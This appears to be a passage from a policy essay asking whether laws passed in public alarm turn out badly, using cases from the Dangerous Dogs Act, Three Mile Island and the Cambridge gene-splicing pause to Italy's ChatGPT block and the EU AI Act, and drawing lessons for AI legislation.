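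Even a perfect ban on pit bulls could not have prevented most serious dog attacks. One member of Parliament pointed out that pit bulls had been responsible for 111 of the 465 serious attacks in London over the previous year. Removing them all would have reduced serious attacks there by at most 24%, and by less if owners had replaced them with other aggressive dogs.

A House of Commons committee later found insufficient evidence that the ban protected the public. UK Parliament's *Changing the dog breed ban is desirable* (2018) reports that hospital admissions for dog attacks had risen by 81% since 2005. This does not prove that the ban failed, because admissions might have risen even more without it. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) used a better method to study a similar ban in Denmark. It compared the number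 of bites treated at a hospital before and after the ban, allowing for the existing trend, and found that the ban had a "highly limited effect".

In 1997 Parliament gave courts more freedom to spare dogs that posed no danger, but it kept the breed ban. In 2023, after more deaths, the government added the XL Bully to the ban. Officials had estimated that Britain had 10,000 of these dogs, but owners registered more than 50,000. The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which advises the government, concluded that ministers had acted under substantial pressure and without adequate data. But the committee also thought the government's delay had made things worse for the dogs. Countryfile's *Two years on* reports that police recorded 4% more dog offenses in 2024 than in 2023, and says it is unclear whether the new ban is reducing harm.

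### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and about half the reactor's core melted. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. Most scientists think too little radiation escaped to cause any detectable harm.

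After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and ordered hundreds of changes to equipment, training and emergency plans. Congress did not ban new reactors. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering et al., 2016) found that American reactors still under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors completed earlier, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

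Using less nuclear power is bad for people's health if they burn coal instead. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity Generation and Health*, estimated that air pollution from European coal plants caused 24.5 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with less than 0.1 for nuclear plants. A one-gigawatt reactor running 60% of the time, which was typical around 1980, produces about 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing it with coal would therefore cause about

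5.3 × 24.5 ≈ 130 deaths a year

Utilities canceled dozens of reactors in the following decade. If coal had replaced 50 of them, about 6,500 more people would have died each year. That estimate is probably too high for the United States, because electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected and some canceled reactors needed no replacement. More direct evidence of harm comes from the Tennessee Valley, where a public utility shut down two nuclear plants in 1985 after regulators had become stricter about safety. Coal plants replaced most of the lost power, and the economist Edson Severnini (2017) found signs that babies' health had worsened where pollution rose most.

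The main dispute is over how many of these losses fear caused. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that utilities were giving up on reactors well before the Three Mile Island accident. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects and canceled nine, and they ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was weak. Peter Lang (2017) estimated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide if its costs had kept falling as they did at first. But his figures show costs rising from the late 1960s, so the accident cannot have started the trend.

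If fear after the accident caused a tenth of those 50 cancellations, it would be responsible for 650 deaths a year instead of 6,500. That would still be a terrible toll from the reaction to an accident that probably killed nobody. But the reaction also had benefits. Companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, training improved, and by the 2000s American reactors were running about 90% of the time, up from 60%. Across roughly 100 gigawatts of reactors, that increase produces as much extra electricity as 50 new reactors would have produced at the old rate. Only part of the improvement is due to the accident, because changes in ownership and better fuel management also contributed.

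### Gene-splicing in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments that moved genes from one organism to another. Two years earlier, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg had asked colleagues to hold off on some of these experiments until they understood the risks. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared that scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. In July the city council voted to suspend the riskier experiments for three months and set up a panel of residents to advise it.

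The panel included a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun and a businessman. Its members heard from scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which the scientists could question one another. The panel needed more time than the council had given it, so the pause lasted about seven months. In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended that the work continue under new federal guidelines with extra local precautions, such as a city committee to oversee it. The council adopted rules along these lines in February.

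Researchers elsewhere had feared that other cities would copy Cambridge and drive the work away. But Cambridge became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology. Companies that moved there knew the rules and had less reason to fear a sudden ban. The city also had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so it might have attracted them anyway.

The feared disasters never happened, and the federal government relaxed its guidelines within a few years. Cambridge had reacted to something close to a false alarm, but it lost only a few months of research. The citizens' panel worked partly because federal scientists had already written detailed guidelines. The residents had to decide whether those guidelines were good enough for their city, which is much easier than inventing rules for a new science.

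### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A handful of cases cannot show how often governments overreact. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out in 2013 for the European Environment Agency, an agency of the European Union. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government had regulated a harmless thing. They counted a case as genuine only if officials had actually imposed a measure and later research had shown, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected danger did not exist. Their list of verdicts adds up as follows:

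| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk created or threatened to create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions. They counted four false alarms in 88 cases, or about 5%, but that figure depends heavily on how people treat the 32 uncertain cases. If officials had regulated all 32 and none of the suspected dangers turned out to be real, the share would be 41%. Among a separate 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged either a real risk or a genuine false alarm, one in eight was a false alarm.

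The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argued that it had called risks real without evidence of harm, for example by treating cautious official assumptions as measurements. Some of its verdicts do look doubtful. It lists the flavoring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA considers it safe.

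Critics can also question whether the agency was neutral. The EU's treaties endorse the precautionary principle, and the agency had already published a volume of cases in which governments acted too late. Tickner had helped write the Wingspread Statement. These interests are a good reason to check the classification, and Hansen and Tickner published their full list so that others could check it. Hansen and Tickner, in turn, suspect that some industries exaggerate the number of false alarms to protect their products.

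The 88 cases came mostly from critics of regulation, who would naturally pick the worst examples, so the share of false alarms among all precautions may be lower than in this list. But critics may also have missed mistakes that nobody complained about, such as a useful chemical that a company never developed. Hansen and Tickner cannot show that missed alarms are more common than false ones either, because the agency set out to collect missed alarms.

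### Who was alarmed?

The four genuine false alarms are also poor evidence about public fear, since officials and scientists started most of them. In 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one. The government's advisers unanimously supported vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford said, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the program in December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in a few of them.

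One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director of the agency in charge thought distributing it would then take too long. The committee never properly discussed the idea, although it would have kept both choices open. Hansen and Tickner think the government should have listened more to people who disagreed, but find the decision understandable given what scientists knew at the time.

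In the saccharin case, the public wanted less regulation. A study found that the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the FDA proposed to ban it. Dieters and people with diabetes protested, so Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats did not apply to humans, so public pressure had reduced the harm from an expert mistake. Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

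The FDA was slow to accept irradiated food amid worrying animal studies and consumers' reluctance to buy it. Hansen and Tickner say consumers lost little because manufacturers could make food safer in other ways, such as better hygiene. In the remaining false alarm, the US government had more corn planted in 1971 because it expected a disease to destroy much of the crop, but the disease did much less damage than the year before.

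The review therefore provides evidence about precautions in general, but little about laws that voters demanded. Its findings also suggest that giving the decision to experts would not prevent false alarms.

### Missed alarms

Missing a real danger can do much more harm than any of these mistakes. A British factory inspector's 1898 report was the first clear and credible warning about asbestos, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after a person breathes in the fibers. Julian Peto and colleagues projected in 1999 that the disease would kill about 250,000 men in western Europe over the following 35 years. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved some 34,000 lives in the Netherlands.

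Asbestos would probably have done less harm if the public had become alarmed sooner. In 1982, British television broadcast *Alice: A Fight for Life*, a documentary about a woman dying of mesothelioma. It horrified viewers, and within about three years the government had introduced licenses for removing asbestos and banned its two most dangerous types. Scientists had known about the danger for decades, but the reaction to a single vivid story led the government to act. The availability heuristic can make people fear the wrong things, but in this case it helped them notice a real danger they had overlooked.

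Asbestos is an extreme example, as is the Dangerous Dogs Act, but it shows how a slow danger can grow while officials wait. The fibers were already in people's lungs by the time the deaths became obvious, so even an immediate ban could not have saved everyone. A similar delay could occur with AI if companies released the weights of a dangerous model months before anyone misused it.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

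Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. A data leak on March 20, 2023, had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Eleven days later, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, saying the company had no proper legal basis for using people's data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

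Italy's data protection authority was enforcing existing EU rules, so it did not need a new law. In April it gave OpenAI a list of changes to make. ChatGPT returned on April 28 with a clearer privacy notice, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and a question asking users their age. Children could lie about their age, so the question achieved little at first. But Italians got new rights over their data after four weeks, while many court cases about data protection take years.

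The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected programmers. Their 2023 paper *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that the Italian users' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also used tools that hide a person's location more, which probably helped them get around the block. The lost output equals about one day's work, or 5% of a month with 20 working days.

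Even that figure may be too high. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The early version of ChatGPT may have misled beginners about as often as it helped them. A block in 2026 would be much more disruptive, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Italy's experience shows that a short emergency measure can do little harm, but it doesn't show that a longer one would be as harmless.

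### A late chapter in the EU AI Act

EU lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI to the AI Act, a large bill, when it was already halfway through the legislative process. The European Commission had spent years preparing its 2021 proposal, which classified AI systems by their use, so a program that selected job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. This did not work well for a model that could do both. National governments had started drafting language on general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they agreed on a version of it on December 6, 2022, six days after the release.

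Members of the European Parliament wrote much more detailed rules in the first half of 2023. In November France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules on the models would hurt European companies, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators were also short of time because they wanted to finish the law before the June 2024 European elections. They reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks, some of them overnight.

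Under the compromise, all providers of general-purpose models must give certain information about them, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Negotiators needed a simple way to identify the most powerful models, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training computation is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, as breed is for a dog. But the Commission can update the threshold and classify individual models on other grounds, so correcting a mistake does not require a new law.

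EU lawmakers left many details of the AI Act to a code of practice that independent experts would draft with companies and other groups. The experts finished it in July 2025, more than two months late and only three weeks before companies' duties began. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused. It is too early to tell whether the rules have made models safer, because the Commission only recently gained the power to enforce them.

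The later delays to the EU's AI Act do not fit the theory that haste makes bad law. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission had planned before ChatGPT existed. The rules on general-purpose models, which negotiators had added under pressure, took effect on schedule. One reason is that the general-purpose rules apply to a small number of companies, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers. The EU also rushed the delay itself, amending the Act eight months after the Commission proposed it. So lawmakers can also rush to loosen a law, and companies' complaints can create as much urgency as public alarm.

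### The trouble with famous cases

People remember the drug law of 1938 for its success and the Dangerous Dogs Act for its failure, but they have forgotten most other laws passed in a hurry. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation*, published in 2009, lists dozens of bills that British governments had rushed through Parliament since 1974. Most of them corrected legal errors or dealt with financial matters. Only two, both from 1991, appear under the heading of public concern. One is the Dangerous Dogs Bill, and the other created tougher penalties for people who take a car without permission and cause damage or injury. The car law is still in force, but few people outside the courts have heard of it.

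Suppose legislators passed 100 laws in alarm and 20 of them were bad. If writers discussed nine-tenths of the bad laws but only a tenth of the good ones, readers would hear about 18 bad laws and 8 good ones. They would conclude that 69% of laws passed in alarm are bad, when the true figure is 20%. They would also need to know how often laws passed calmly are bad before they could blame the alarm.

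These cases help explain how laws go wrong, but they are less useful for estimating how often that happens. Researchers could improve the estimate by matching every law on a list of fast-tracked laws with an ordinary law on a similar subject, then comparing how often legislators later repealed or rewrote each kind. The comparison would still be imperfect, because legislators may keep a bad law out of fear or repeal a good one under pressure from industry.

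### Preparation, design and repair

The laws that turned out well and those that turned out badly were passed at similar speeds. Congress passed the 1962 drug law less than three months after Kefauver alerted the press, and Parliament took eleven weeks over the Dangerous Dogs Act.

| Case | From alarm to decision | What existed beforehand | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 | 8 months | A general bill, five years old | Still in force, with amendments |
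| US drug law, 1962 | 3 months | Three years of hearings and a bill | Still in force, with amendments |
| US swine flu program, 1976 | 2 months | No agreed plan for this strain | Stopped within the year |
| Cambridge gene-splicing pause, 1976 | 1 month | Draft federal guidelines | Replaced by rules after 7 months |
| UK Dangerous Dogs Act, 1991 | 11 weeks | A consultation on other measures | Still in force, and extended |
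| Italy's ChatGPT block, 2023 | 11 days | EU data protection law | Lifted after 4 weeks |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | 1 year | A proposal for other kinds of AI | In force since August 2025 |

An existing draft seems to help, even an incomplete one, especially if people have already debated it. In 1938 and 1962, legislators added important safety provisions at the last minute, but they already understood the rest of the bills, and an experienced agency was ready to enforce them. British ministers also had earlier proposals for controlling dogs, but they built their law around a breed ban instead. Several American bills on AI had existed for months before September 2026, so Congress would be closer to the position of legislators in 1938 if it used one of them than if it wrote a new one in a week.

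A law's design matters at least as much. The 1938 law made companies show that each new drug was safe, so it also applied to thalidomide, which did not exist when Congress wrote it. The dog ban instead named the types of dog that had been in the news. An AI law that required developers to test for dangerous capabilities would resemble the drug law. A ban on swarms of agents, passed because of the break-in at Hugging Face, might be out of date as soon as another kind of system caused trouble. Expert advice makes a good design more likely, but the swine flu program shows that experts need time to disagree.

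Mistakes did the least harm where the measure was easy to end. Cambridge's pause had a time limit, and Italy's authority could lift its own order. The House of Lords committee recommended that all fast-tracked laws normally expire unless Parliament renews them, and that Parliament review them, ideally within a year, according to Washminster's *Fast Track Legislation* (2009).

An expiry date does not guarantee that legislators will reconsider a law. In November 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. The law was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for more than 25 years. An expiry date can also end a good law. If the drug law of 1938 had lapsed in 1940, its supporters would have had to pass it again when most people had forgotten the elixir but the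 companies it regulated still knew what it cost them.

A scheduled review without automatic expiry avoids that danger, but reviewers need evidence. The Animal Sentience Committee found that nobody in Britain had to report dog bites, so more than 30 years after the ban there were no reliable figures on how often different breeds bit people. If legislators require AI companies to report serious incidents, they will have at least some data when they review the law.
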